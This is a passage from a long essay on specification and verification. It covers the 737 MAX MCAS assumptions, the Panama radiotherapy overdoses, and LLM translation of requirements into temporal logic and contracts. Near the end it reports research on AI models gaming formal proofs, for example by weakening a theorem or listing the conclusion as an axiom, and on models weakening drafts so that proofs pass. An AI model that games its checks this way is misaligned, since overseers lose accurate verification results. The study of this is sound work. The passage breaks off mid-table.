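Under the original limit, a single activation would have ended before the pilot was expected to respond, so a slow pilot would have been no worse off than a quick one. Under the raised limit, the pilot's reaction time determined how far the stabilizer moved. Both Lion Air crews who experienced the fault took about eight seconds to respond, according to Malaysiakini's coverage of the Indonesian report. The first automatic movement lasted about ten seconds on the Lion Air accident flight and nine on the Ethiopian one, long enough to reach or nearly reach the new limit.

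The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study published in 2013 had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Some private pilots in FAA studies took minutes. Test pilots who know which failure is coming are also a poor guide to how airline pilots will react when they expect an ordinary flight.

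Boeing had tested its assumptions in a simulator, but only by making the stabilizer move. In a real flight, the false reading also set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The real crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, instead of the single one Boeing had simulated.

The three crews that faced the fault responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the pilots noticed the pattern after several activations, switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 activations over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched the motor off too, but the stabilizer was still far out of position. To move it without the motor, pilots have to turn a wheel by hand, which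 gets harder as speed increases. The flight data suggest that the crew switched the motor back on, and MCAS then moved the stabilizer again. Only one crew in three handled the failure, and a safety argument that relies on the pilot is sound only if pilots handle it nearly every time.

### How the larger limit got past reassessment

After Boeing decided in March 2016 to revise MCAS for low speeds, pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator, and the hazard rating stayed the same. But the written system safety assessment was never updated past Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

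Boeing's reason was that high speed was the critical case. The same stabilizer movement does have more effect at high speed, but the new limit was about four times the old one, so the two cases no longer involved the same movement.

Boeing had already missed the danger of a single faulty sensor through a similar argument from the worst case. Its analysis of sensor failures covered only one combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Since this was already catastrophic, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But a single false reading is much more likely than that combination, and MCAS had made such a reading much more dangerous. Boeing also concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, reasoning that the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time.

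The certification rules made the gap easier to miss. For a new version of an existing aircraft, they concentrate on what has changed and what the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not cover the sensors' effect on MCAS. The description of MCAS also disappeared from the draft of the pilots' operating manual around the time of Revision D, even though the rating was based on the assumption that pilots would deal with an MCAS malfunction.

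The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority among the safety issues, and Boeing's redesign addressed all three. The revised MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and moves the stabilizer only as far as pilots can override with the control column.

### A proof that MCAS works as intended

A formal specification could have captured the original design exactly. Its main rules, slightly simplified, are

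always (push → (manual and flaps_up and reading > threshold))

always (moved ≤ 0.6)

where "push" means that MCAS commands the nose down, "reading" is the value from the sensor in use, and "moved" is the stabilizer movement in one activation, in degrees. When Boeing raised the limit, an engineer would have changed 0.6 to 2.5 in both the program and the formula, and the proof would have succeeded again. Nothing in the flight data suggests that the software broke either rule in the accidents.

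The engineers would have learned more by formalising the requirement that the aircraft stays controllable. Suppose, hypothetically, that pilots can keep it level as long as the stabilizer is no more than 1.5 degrees out of position. With the 0.6-degree limit, the prover can deduce that one activation is safe without any assumption about the pilot. With the 2.5-degree limit, the deduction fails, and the engineers can repair it only by adding an assumption such as "whenever MCAS pushes the nose down by mistake, the pilot stops it within four seconds". They would then have seen that the new limit made safety depend on the pilot's reaction time. But they could have justified the assumption by citing the FAA's guidance, and the prover would have accepted it.

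The hazard rating also influences which formulas anyone writes. A more serious rating would probably have led to a requirement like this one:

always (push → (left > threshold and right > threshold))

The original design violates this formula because it could act on one sensor. Nobody needed to write the formula because the rating was "major".

### The Panama overexposures

In Panama, the misjudgement was about how people would enter data. Between August 2000 and March 2001, the country's National Oncology Institute gave 28 cancer patients far more radiation than prescribed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that eight had died by the time its team arrived in May 2001, at least five of them probably from the radiation. The team expected about three-quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious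 complications.

The hospital used Multidata's planning software to calculate how long to leave the radiation beam on. Staff placed shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, and a physicist traced each block's outline into the computer. The software could map the dose for at most four blocks per beam direction, but one doctor wanted maps for treatments with five.

At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation. The computer then counted some scattered radiation that the fifth block actually prevented, so patients received a few per cent too little. The physicists understood this error and accepted it as a temporary solution. In August 2000 they found what looked like a better method, which was to enter all the blocks as if they were one. They traced the inner edges of the blocks in one loop and then the outer edges in another. The software accepted this,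 but the result depended on the direction of the loops:

| How the physicist entered the blocks | Diagram of the blocks | Calculated treatment time |
|---|---|---|
| Each block separately | Correct | Correct |
| Two loops in opposite directions | Correct | Essentially correct |
| Two loops in the same direction | Correct | About twice as long as it should be |

The IAEA's team reproduced the error with a single small block in a corner of the beam, so the number of blocks was not the cause. With two loops in the same direction, the software calculated about half the true dose at a depth of ten centimetres, so it doubled the treatment time.

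The manual stated the four-block limit but gave no instructions for tracing the outlines. Another section, on the calculations, described each block as a separate outline and said it made no difference whether the outline went clockwise or anticlockwise. A physicist who read this could reasonably have concluded that direction never mattered. The screen showed no warning when someone entered two loops.

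Multidata told users in its manual, partly in capital letters, to verify all results independently. The hospital's physicists checked that numbers had been copied correctly from the computer into patients' charts, but they didn't check the computer's calculations. When doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in patients in November 2000 and asked for a review, the physicists went through the charts and found nothing wrong. Outside auditors tested the software in February 2001 with one block, entered normally, because nobody had told them about the new method. The manufacturer relied on users to catch calculation errors, but the users assumed the calculations were right.

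### Preconditions that people must meet

A contract for the routine that calculates treatment time might have the precondition that each outline is a single loop that does not cross itself, and the postcondition that the calculated time delivers the prescribed dose. A program could satisfy this contract and still double the dose when an outline has two loops, because the postcondition only has to hold when the precondition is true.

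If another program supplies the outlines, a prover can check that it always meets the precondition. If a physicist traces them by hand, the precondition becomes a domain assumption about the physicist. A safer contract would accept any outline and guarantee that the program either calculates the right time or rejects the outline with a warning. The proof would then fail until the developers had dealt with double loops. (The IAEA's team tested the finished program rather than its specification, so the doubling may have been an ordinary coding error. Under the weaker contract, a prover would have missed it either way.)

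An LLM drafting this contract would quite likely address outlines that cross themselves or contain two loops, because these are well-known problems in geometry software. But it might do so by excluding them with a precondition, as is usual in formal contracts, which would leave the user unprotected. Engineers could reduce this risk with a rule that no routine may have a precondition on data that people enter directly.

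### What infusion-pump recalls count

Recall data make errors of this kind look rare. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, studied 70 US recalls between 2001 and 2017 of pumps that deliver drugs or fluids to patients. All were in the most serious of the FDA's three classes. Some had more than one direct cause, which gave 72 causes in total:

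| Direct cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The device itself | 64 | 89% |
| Interaction between operator and device | 6 | 8% |
| Interaction between patient and device | 2 | 3% |

Software failures accounted for 17 of the device causes, roughly a quarter of all 72 direct causes. Of the six operator causes, four were problems with the controls and two were wrong labels. A wrong label is a manufacturing mistake rather than a misjudgement of the user, so only the four control problems clearly resemble the cases in this section.

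These figures probably understate the problem. Manufacturers recall pumps for faults in the pump, so a nurse's mistake with a confusing but working screen may never lead to a recall. The study also records only the direct cause, which in the MAX accidents would presumably have been a faulty sensor. The FDA attributes 28 of the 70 recalls to "device design" and one to "use error", labels that are as uninformative here as in Chen and colleagues' larger count.

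### Hazard analysis with language models

Engineers look for dangers like these with hazard analysis. In one method, Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they take each command that a person or a controller can give and ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, is given when it should not be, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long, or stops too soon. For MCAS's nose-down command, these questions lead quickly to the hazards of pushing the nose down when the aircraft is nowhere near a stall and of pushing it down for too long.

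An LLM could work through these questions for hundreds of commands and seems likely to find such obvious cases. But Boeing's list of hazards already included an unintended MCAS activation that continued to the limit, and Boeing misjudged how serious that would be. A model could be very good at finding hazards and still make the same mistake.

The natural way to test a model is to compare its answers with those of experts, which has a similar weakness because the experts can be wrong. A model that rated the MCAS failure "major" in 2016 would have received full marks for agreeing with Boeing's specialists. A more informative test would compare the model's predictions with how ordinary users behave in a simulator, or with accidents that happened after its training ended.

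The experiments on missing requirements provide only indirect evidence. In Tagliaferro's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro preview overlooked the person's fatigue, which is the sort of fact about users that matters here. But neither that experiment nor Shefa's asked a model to rate a hazard or predict how quickly someone would react, and a model could be better or worse at those tasks.

A model might also invent hazards, which would cause problems even if experts could recognise them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that certification already focuses on many small details, which may leave less opportunity to see the whole picture. A model that added 200 far-fetched hazards to Boeing's analysis could have made the important one harder to notice.

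An LLM might either repeat or catch a wrong assumption about reaction times. The assumption that pilots act immediately appears in official guidance, so a model asked for an assessment that complies with the guidance would probably repeat it. But studies that contradicted it were available before the MAX entered service, and a model asked what evidence supports four seconds might have found them, even if the engineers never read research on pilot behaviour. A model trained on later writing about the MAX should get reaction times right for pilots, but perhaps not for nurses or train drivers.

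### Asking a model for its assumptions

The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that asking an LLM to list the assumptions behind each specification it drafts is not enough. Boeing had written its assumptions down, but it kept them in internal "coordination sheets", separate from its requirements database. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no obvious way for a design change to trigger another look at them.

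A prover could make the list more useful by showing which assumptions each safety requirement depends on. An LLM would write each assumption as a formula, and engineers would rerun the proof of the requirement with one assumption removed at a time. If the proof still succeeds, the requirement does not depend on that assumption. If it fails, someone should look for evidence that the assumption is true. In the invented example with the 1.5-degree margin, the four-second assumption about the pilot's reaction time is unnecessary under the original limit and essential under the new one. Rerunning the proofs after every change would therefore have drawn attention to that assumption in March 2016. Engineers could also give less attention to far-fetched assumptions that no proof depends on.

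This works only for assumptions written as separate formulas. If an LLM's model of the aircraft includes a pilot who always responds in four seconds, there is no formula to remove, and the proof will succeed without anyone noticing that it depends on the pilot. As with a sensor, it is safer to start with a pilot who may do anything at any time, including nothing, and add restrictions one by one. Each restriction then needs evidence from people like those who will use the system. The reviewers pointed out that Boeing's test pilots were not representative of airline pilots.

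## Turning a correct requirement into the wrong formula

Even when the requirement is right and the assumptions are true, someone still has to write the requirement as a formula, and the formula may mean something different. A translation error of this kind can be a single missing word. The rule for train doors, for example, is

always (speed ≠ 0 → doors = closed)

Without "always", the formula applies only to the first state of a run. A train normally starts at a standstill, so in that state "speed ≠ 0" is false and the shortened formula is true, whatever the doors do later. A prover would therefore accept a controller that opens the doors at full speed.

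### How often people get LTL wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most common mistake people make when they write LTL is leaving out "always". The researchers began the study after a speaker at a research talk on robot planning explained LTL incorrectly and the rest of the audience didn't notice. Between 2020 and 2022 they surveyed 158 students on a US university's logic course and 29 researchers, mostly in formal methods.

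The first group of 90 students helped to develop the questions. The others answered questions about very simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. They translated English sentences into LTL and LTL formulas into English:

| Group | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when reading formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
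| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was about twice as error-prone as reading them. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 also misunderstood "until", not realising that "P until Q" requires Q to happen at some point.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports a second set of surveys, which collected more than 3,000 answers. Two classes of students on a specialised course got 21% and 25% of their written formulas wrong. Researchers at a symposium on temporal logic got 34% wrong, though many answered in a hurry. Beginners got about 65% wrong. Some of the questions concerned a variant of LTL for finite sequences, so these rates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

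One question asked for a formula for "Red is on exactly once". Fourteen people, experts among them, wrote

eventually (red and next always (not red))

This correctly describes the last time the red light is on, but it allows any number of earlier times. A correct formula also rules those out:

(not red) until (red and next always (not red))

The respondents worked alone and mostly without tools that could have shown them what their formulas meant, but the sentences were far simpler than real requirements. Their error rates therefore do not measure how many mistakes remain in finished specifications. An LLM that gets a quarter of its formulas wrong at the first attempt would be doing about as well as trained people do in a quick test.

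### Six models and fifteen requirements

LLMs did roughly that well in a test by Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. The test gave six models from 2025 the same 15 requirements, taken from seven real requirements documents. Each model saw two worked examples and translated each requirement five times, in separate sessions. Newcomb and Ochoa checked the six models' 450 formulas by hand against their own translations and accepted any formula with the right meaning.

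| Model | Success at the first attempt | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The second column matters less in practice, because someone who can pick the right formula out of five must already understand LTL well. Roughly 115 of the 450 formulas were wrong, some for more than one reason:

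| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A proposition is badly formed | 29 |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| A temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| The model defined a proposition and did not use it | 12 |
| A proposition is in the negative | 8 |
| The formula implies something the requirement does not | 7 |
| An operator is used wrongly | 6 |
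| The syntax is wrong | 2 |

Two of the 15 requirements accounted for about two-fifths of the wrong formulas, though neither was especially long or complicated. Newcomb and Ochoa had rated another requirement as hard, but every model got it right every time. It calls for repeating a failed connection attempt until one of several things happens, and its wording already has the structure of an LTL formula, with a condition, a response and an "until".

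Under one of the two difficult requirements, only the user who started a call may talk, and the others may only listen. The models got it right in eight of 30 attempts. Their formulas often covered one group of users and omitted the other. For example, the formula `always (initiator → may_talk)` would let everyone else talk too.

With so few requirements, the success rates are rough. Replacing one requirement that every model translated correctly with one that no model could translate would lower every rate by almost seven percentage points. The marking may also have been slightly generous. One GPT-5.2 formula that Newcomb and Ochoa counted as correct has the form (f or not a) → next e, with no "always". Unless that requirement concerns only the moment when the system starts, leaving out "always" is a mistake, and it is the one people make most often.

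### An override that is never forbidden

The other difficult requirement allows manual override of an automatic mode selection except during EMCON and HERO conditions. In military usage, EMCON restricts radio emissions, and HERO refers to the danger that radio waves could set off munitions, so an override at the wrong time might be dangerous. GPT-5-mini wrote a typical wrong draft. Apart from a "next" before the last proposition, which does not affect the argument, it was

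always ((automatic and not EMCON and not HERO) → permitted)

Suppose automatic selection is active. The truth table then has eight rows:

| EMCON | HERO | Override permitted | Requirement | Draft formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | met | true |
| no | no | no | violated | false |
| yes | no | no | met | true |
| yes | no | yes | **violated** | **true** |
| no | yes | no | met | true |
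| no | yes | yes | **violated** | **true** |
| yes | yes | no | met | true |
| yes | yes | yes | **violated** | **true** |

An implication is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. During EMCON or HERO the left side is false, so the formula is true whether or not the system permits an override. The only violation it excludes is the harmless-looking one in the second row, where the system refuses an override that it should allow. A program that permits overrides at all times would pass the proof. (If "EMCON and HERO" meant only the two together, the last row would still be wrong.)

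The missing half of the requirement is

always ((EMCON or HERO) → not permitted)

On its own, this formula would accept a program that never permits an override, so the specification needs both implications. "If and only if" would combine them, but the prompt did not list it as an allowed operator, and Newcomb and Ochoa counted the one time it appeared as an error. Excluding it may have made the task slightly harder, although writing the two implications separately is equivalent.

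The draft is easy to mistake for a correct formula because, in English, "Override is permitted when neither condition applies" suggests to most readers that override is otherwise forbidden. An implication in logic does not rule it out in other cases. Only five of the 30 drafts were correct. Four of the six models failed in all five attempts, so comparing drafts from one of those models could not have turned up a correct one.

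### Implied timing and nested conditions

Real requirements often leave timing implicit and nest conditions inside one another. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems, one for finding the Sun and one for managing propulsion. Nearly two-thirds had at least two layers of nested conditions, compared with a tenth of the sentences in common academic tests. GPT-4o, from 2024, included 98.5% of the necessary propositions but often combined them wrongly, so it wrote correct formulas for only 49 of the requirements (44%).

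Their system, Req2LTL, which preceded AeroReq2LTL, has the model take a requirement apart in steps instead of writing LTL directly. Suppose a requirement says that, in valid mode, a warning light must eventually come on if the temperature exceeds 50. The steps are roughly these:

1. The model identifies the overall scope, which is "in valid mode". Since this is a mode, the formula will start with "always" and have the mode as its first condition.
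2. It splits the rest at "if" into a condition (the temperature exceeds 50) and a consequence.
3. It separates "eventually" from the consequence, which leaves the basic statement that the light is on.
4. A program checks the resulting tree for structural mistakes and converts it to LTL by fixed rules.

The result is

always (valid → (temperature > 50 → eventually light = on))

With this method, GPT-4o got 99 of the 112 requirements right (88%), and the success rate of DeepSeek-V3, another model from 2024, rose from 35% to 87%. When GPT-4o had to produce the same tree all at once, its rate fell to 59%, so much of the gain came from working in steps. Newer models that reason before they answer may do some of this without being told to, which would make the gain smaller. The test also left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because plain LTL can't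 express them.

All 13 remaining errors came from ambiguous or incomplete wording. One requirement was for the system to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. The model wrote "eventually", which allows any delay, while the experts wanted "next". Engineers corrected the 13 formulas within ten minutes using a diagram of the tree, but they already knew which formulas were wrong, whereas on a new project they would have to find the errors first.

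The experts' own formulas are not beyond doubt either. One requirement concerns a spacecraft that finds its orientation with two inertial navigation modules. It must use a weighted average of their readings unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula, shortened, is

always (dual → (average until (single or GPS)))

GPT-4o instead wrote

always ((dual and not single and not GPS) → average)

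Ma and colleagues count the second formula as wrong because it treats "unless" as a simple negation. But the first, their reference formula, uses "until", so it requires the spacecraft to eventually switch to a single module or regain GPS. If both modules keep working and GPS never returns, the spacecraft violates the reference formula while meeting the requirement. GPT-4o's version allows this behaviour and seems closer to the English. Two annotators had independently translated each requirement and a senior engineer had reviewed the results, yet the reference formula appears to contain the same misunderstanding of "until" as the students' answers. The 44% and 88% therefore measure agreement with the experts' formulas, which may be wrong.

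### Results from 2026 models

More recent models still often write the wrong formula. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 LTL formulas, mostly at random, turned them into English by fixed rules, and had other LLMs rephrase the sentences. They then asked five models to recover the formulas and used a program to check whether each answer had the same meaning as the original. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 68% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 63% and the slightly older GPT-5.4 in 59%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised these figures by at most four percentage points.

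Success fell as the formulas became larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested. It was linked most strongly to the size of each formula's automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the sequences of states for which the formula is true. The length of the English sentence mattered much less. Some of the formulas had up to nine nested temporal operators and were more complex than anything an engineer would write, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary requirements. However, Opus 4.7 did worse, at 48%, when the sentences were instructions to a robot that moves between coloured areas, a task that also required working out which proposition each phrase referred to.

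Many apparent errors came from the test sentences. Bayat and colleagues inspected the sentences that every model had failed on and rewrote many of them, about 29% of all the paraphrases. This raised the average success rate by about ten points. The LLMs that rephrased the sentences had presumably changed the meaning of some and made others unclear.

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in four widely used sets of test sentences. One sentence tells a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. It doesn't say whether the robot may pass through the second place before the first, but the official answer assumes that it may. The team removed 60 examples from two of the sets because a strict and a loose reading led to different formulas. The success rate of two 2026 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, then rose from 86% to 93% on one set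 and from 77% to 97% on the other.

So current models can translate short, clear sentences almost perfectly. But real requirements include ambiguous ones, and a model asked only for a formula will formalize one reading without mentioning the other. Saha and colleagues also tested the two models on sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, compared with nine in one of the standard sets. They ran each model at two settings of randomness, and the four resulting formulas all had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% of the short sentences. If each section has one correct meaning, at least one of the four formulas was wrong for three-quarters of the sections.

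Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the strongest models of late 2026. They would probably do better than Opus 4.7, but the ambiguity in the requirements would remain.

### Loud and silent errors

The harm a wrong formula does depends on whether anything reveals it. A loud error makes a tool stop and report a problem, which takes time to fix. A silent error can end up in a finished system, because the tool accepts the formula and the proof succeeds even though the system may violate the requirement.

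*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of the two. VeriFast is a tool that checks C programs against contracts and tracks which part of a program may use which piece of memory. It also needs many hints. For example, if a contract requires a list that never loops back on itself, whoever writes it has to tell the tool where to apply the definition of such a list.

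The researchers gave 303 C functions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, models from 2024 and 2025. Each function came in three versions: one with an English description of its behaviour, one with a formal contract, and one with a more detailed formal contract. The models had to supply everything else that VeriFast needed. Only 855 of the 2,727 results (31%) passed. Fan and colleagues then repaired 354 of the failures by hand and recorded 1,652 errors:

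- **Syntax and type errors (23%).** VeriFast could not read the file.
- **Practical errors (71%).** The logic was acceptable, but the tool needed more or different hints, usually about memory.
- **Theoretical errors (6%).** The specification was logically wrong or too weak to complete the proof.

These errors are loud, since they came from functions that VeriFast had rejected. The researchers looked for silent errors separately, by comparing the contracts in the results with the originals. They found 116 contracts that were weaker than they should have been, and 114 of these came from English descriptions. That is one in eight of the results based on English, compared with two of the 1,818 based on formal contracts. The models rarely damaged a formal contract but often lost something when they had to write one themselves. (Some of the 116 presumably failed the proof for other reasons. The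 two people who judged each contract also disagreed fairly often, partly because the English was ambiguous.)

We can therefore infer almost nothing about silent errors from the 31% pass rate. If a later model passed VeriFast 95% of the time, it might only be better at hints, and one in eight of its contracts could still be too weak. People also often send a tool's error messages back to the model and let it try again. This removes loud errors but not silent ones, and it adds new silent errors when the model weakens a draft to make a proof succeed.

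In Req2LTL's test, 12 of the 112 formulas GPT-4o wrote on its own had invalid syntax. With the full system, none did, so a syntax check would have caught none of the 13 remaining errors. A related tool, *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), rejects translations that seem unreliable. According to its documentation, the rejected examples "parse and read fluently".

Most of the errors in Newcomb and Ochoa's table could also be silent. A parser would reject the two with wrong syntax, and a simple script could find the 12 unused propositions. The 23 formulas that can be true even when the requirement is violated are silent by definition. An error that omits part of the requirement is silent if the model drops an obligation, because the formula becomes too weak and the proof succeeds. If the model drops an exception, the formula becomes too strict and a correct program fails the proof.

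When a proof fails because the formula for a requirement is too strong, engineers who trust the formula may change a correct program. When the formula for an assumption is too strong, the proof does not fail, so the error can go unnoticed. This could happen with an assumption such as the one that Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors give no false signals below 40 metres. If a translation left out "below 40 metres", the assumption would exclude all false signals, including those from the unfolding legs, and the proof would not cover the sequence of events that probably destroyed the lander. Engineers should therefore check mainly whether formulas for requirements are too weak and whether formulas for assumptions are too strong.

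### Errors that models remove, share and add

No study has given people and LLMs the same requirements, so any comparison is approximate. People in the surveys left out necessary parentheses and mixed symbols with words. LLMs rarely make syntax errors in LTL (two in 450 formulas), and their notation is fairly consistent. Some used → when the prompt asked for ->, but a short program can correct that. The improvement does not extend to VeriFast's language, which is much less common and more complicated than LTL. The older models in the VeriFast study made 383 syntax and type errors in the failures that the researchers repaired.

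Models, like people, tend to leave out temporal operators and lose track of when a condition applies. This is unsurprising, because the English often omits the same information. "The doors are closed when the train is moving" doesn't include the word "always", but people supply it without thinking. Models may also have learned from published formulas that contain mistakes. Saha and colleagues discarded 18 examples from the four test sets because the official formula was wrong, trivial or unsuitable for finite sequences.

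It is harder to say whether people would make the override mistake as often as the models did, because the surveys covered coloured lights and a toy locomotive but apparently not permissions with exceptions. People confuse "if" with "only if" in everyday reasoning, so the override mistake may well be another error that people and models share.

Badly formed propositions could be an error that models add, although the surveys can't confirm this because they supplied the propositions. Newcomb and Ochoa found that models often packed several conditions into one proposition or created two propositions for a single fact, such as "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". To a prover, these are unrelated. Suppose the formula is

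always (unsuccessful → eventually retry)

and the program records a failure only by setting "successful" to false. Since "unsuccessful" never becomes true, the formula holds even if the program never retries. GPT-4o's 98.5% score for finding propositions in the spacecraft requirements does not contradict this, because those requirements tend to name specific variables and thresholds, and the score does not measure whether the propositions fit together. Engineers can avoid much of the problem by giving the model a fixed list of propositions, at the cost of writing the list.

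Models are also more likely than a group of people to repeat the same mistake. If several engineers translate a project's requirements, they will probably make different mistakes, and one may notice another's. A model that misreads "except" in one requirement is likely to misread it in others, which could affect the whole specification but also makes the error easier to look for. Engineers could search the requirements for words such as "except", "only" and "unless" and check the corresponding formulas by hand. They could also tell the model to write what the system must allow and what it must forbid as two separate formulas, though nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

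## Specifications that are too easy to satisfy

The faulty override formula was a weak specification because the models misread a sentence. A specification can also be weak because its writer stated only one true and relevant property. A narrow specification is correct but covers only some inputs or conditions. A vacuous one holds for a trivial reason, for example because its condition never arises. All of these errors are silent because the prover reports success.

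### A contract for sorting

Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and the only postcondition in its contract is that the result is in increasing order:

for any two positions i < j in the result, result[i] ≤ result[j]

This contract restricts the order of the result but not its contents, so a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. An empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 also passes.

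The missing clause has to connect the result to the input. A first attempt might be that every number in the input also appears in the result. This excludes the empty list (unless the input is empty too), but a program that drops repeated numbers still passes. The full clause counts them:

for every number v, v occurs as often in the result as in the input

With the input 3, 1, 3, three programs fare as follows:

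| Program | Result | Order only | Order, and every input number appears | Order, and equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | empty | passes | fails | fails |
| Sorts and drops repeats | 1, 3 | passes | passes | fails |
| Sorts correctly | 1, 3, 3 | passes | passes | passes |

With the counting clause, exactly one result is acceptable for each input, so no further clause could make the postcondition stronger.

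The correct program passes under all three contracts, so the engineer gets the same message from the prover with each one, and weak contracts go unnoticed. The results differ only if the program is wrong or someone later breaks it, perhaps by asking an LLM to make it faster.

Preconditions can make even the full contract too easy to satisfy. If the contract applies only to lists without repeats, it is narrow, and the program that drops repeats passes again. If one precondition requires the list to have at least one element and another requires its length to be zero, no input meets both, so the contract is vacuous and every program passes.

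### Vacuous formulas in chip design

Hardware engineers had this problem long before LLMs. In a 2001 paper on detecting vacuous formulas efficiently, Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously when they first ran a prover on a new chip design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the chip's surroundings. The 20% is a rule of thumb from specialists rather than a careful count, but it shows that skilled people often write formulas that check nothing.

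Their method is to replace part of the formula and see whether the result changes. Take the rule for train doors:

always (speed ≠ 0 → doors = closed)

Suppose the engineers' model of the train has the speed signal stuck at zero by mistake. The rule passes. They then replace "doors = closed" with "false" and run the prover again:

always (speed ≠ 0 → false)

This formula means that the speed signal is always zero. It fails in a sensible model, with an ordinary journey as the counterexample. If it passes, as it does in the faulty model, the original rule never restricted the doors. Because "false" is the strictest possible replacement for that part of the formula, no other replacement would have failed either, so one extra run is enough to test that part.

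The method takes little computation. *LASA* (2025), which describes a system that uses an LLM to write security properties for chips and checks them for vacuity, estimates that it needs roughly one extra run for each part of the formula. The problem can become much harder if the same part occurs several times. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, commercial tools now routinely check for vacuity. A vacuity check would catch one of the faults that LLMs seem to add, the formula about a failed connection whose proposition "unsuccessful" never becomes true.

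Some vacuous passes are harmless, despite IBM's experience. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. For example, a rule might require an alarm whenever a train moves with its doors open. If the door controls work, the train never moves with its doors open, so the rule passes vacuously for a good reason. Someone has to tell the harmless cases from the others, which takes longer if an LLM has written hundreds of formulas that nobody on the project knows well.

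Program verifiers use a similar test. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, part of the manual for a commercial verifier, describes a check that adds the claim "false" to the end of each rule. If the prover accepts that claim, no input reaches the end of the rule. According to the manual, the cause is often a combination of requirements rather than a single one.

Engineers can also check for vacuity before anyone has written a program. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines a specification as inherently vacuous if a simpler one has the same meaning, and shows that these are exactly the specifications that are vacuous in every system. For example, always (speed ≠ 0 → (doors = closed or speed ≠ 0)) is true of any train. The test needs only the formula, so engineers could run it on each LLM draft as it arrives.

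None of these checks would reject the sorting contract that requires only increasing order. The routine reaches its end for every input, and replacing the clause with "false" makes the proof fail, so the clause restricts the program. Mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately break the program and run the proof again, can reveal that the clause doesn't restrict it enough. If the proof still succeeds after someone deletes the line that copies numbers into the result, the contract is too weak.

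### Do models weaken the statement to get a proof?

Unlike the IBM engineers, an AI agent might gain something from a vacuous pass. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of finding the bug.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested this with logic problems. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English, and the model has to decide whether the premises make the conclusion true, false or uncertain. The model translates the problem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The premises become axioms, which a proof may assume, and the conclusion becomes a theorem, which the model tries to prove or disprove. Lean checks the proof but not the translation, so a model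 could cheat by listing the conclusion among the axioms. Kim and colleagues counted a faulty translation as gaming if it allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not, whatever the reason for the fault.

They gave 303 problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and ran each condition three times. In the first condition, the model chose its own answer. In the second, they told it which answer to prove but let it report failure. In the third, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, and removed the example of a model reporting failure. In the last, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and then, in a separate step, had to prove the theorem without changing either.

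For GPT-5 on the 203 problems from a collection called FOLIO, the results were:

| Condition | Problems with no valid proof, by the official answers | GPT-5 reported "uncertain" or failure | Share of its other answers that were right |
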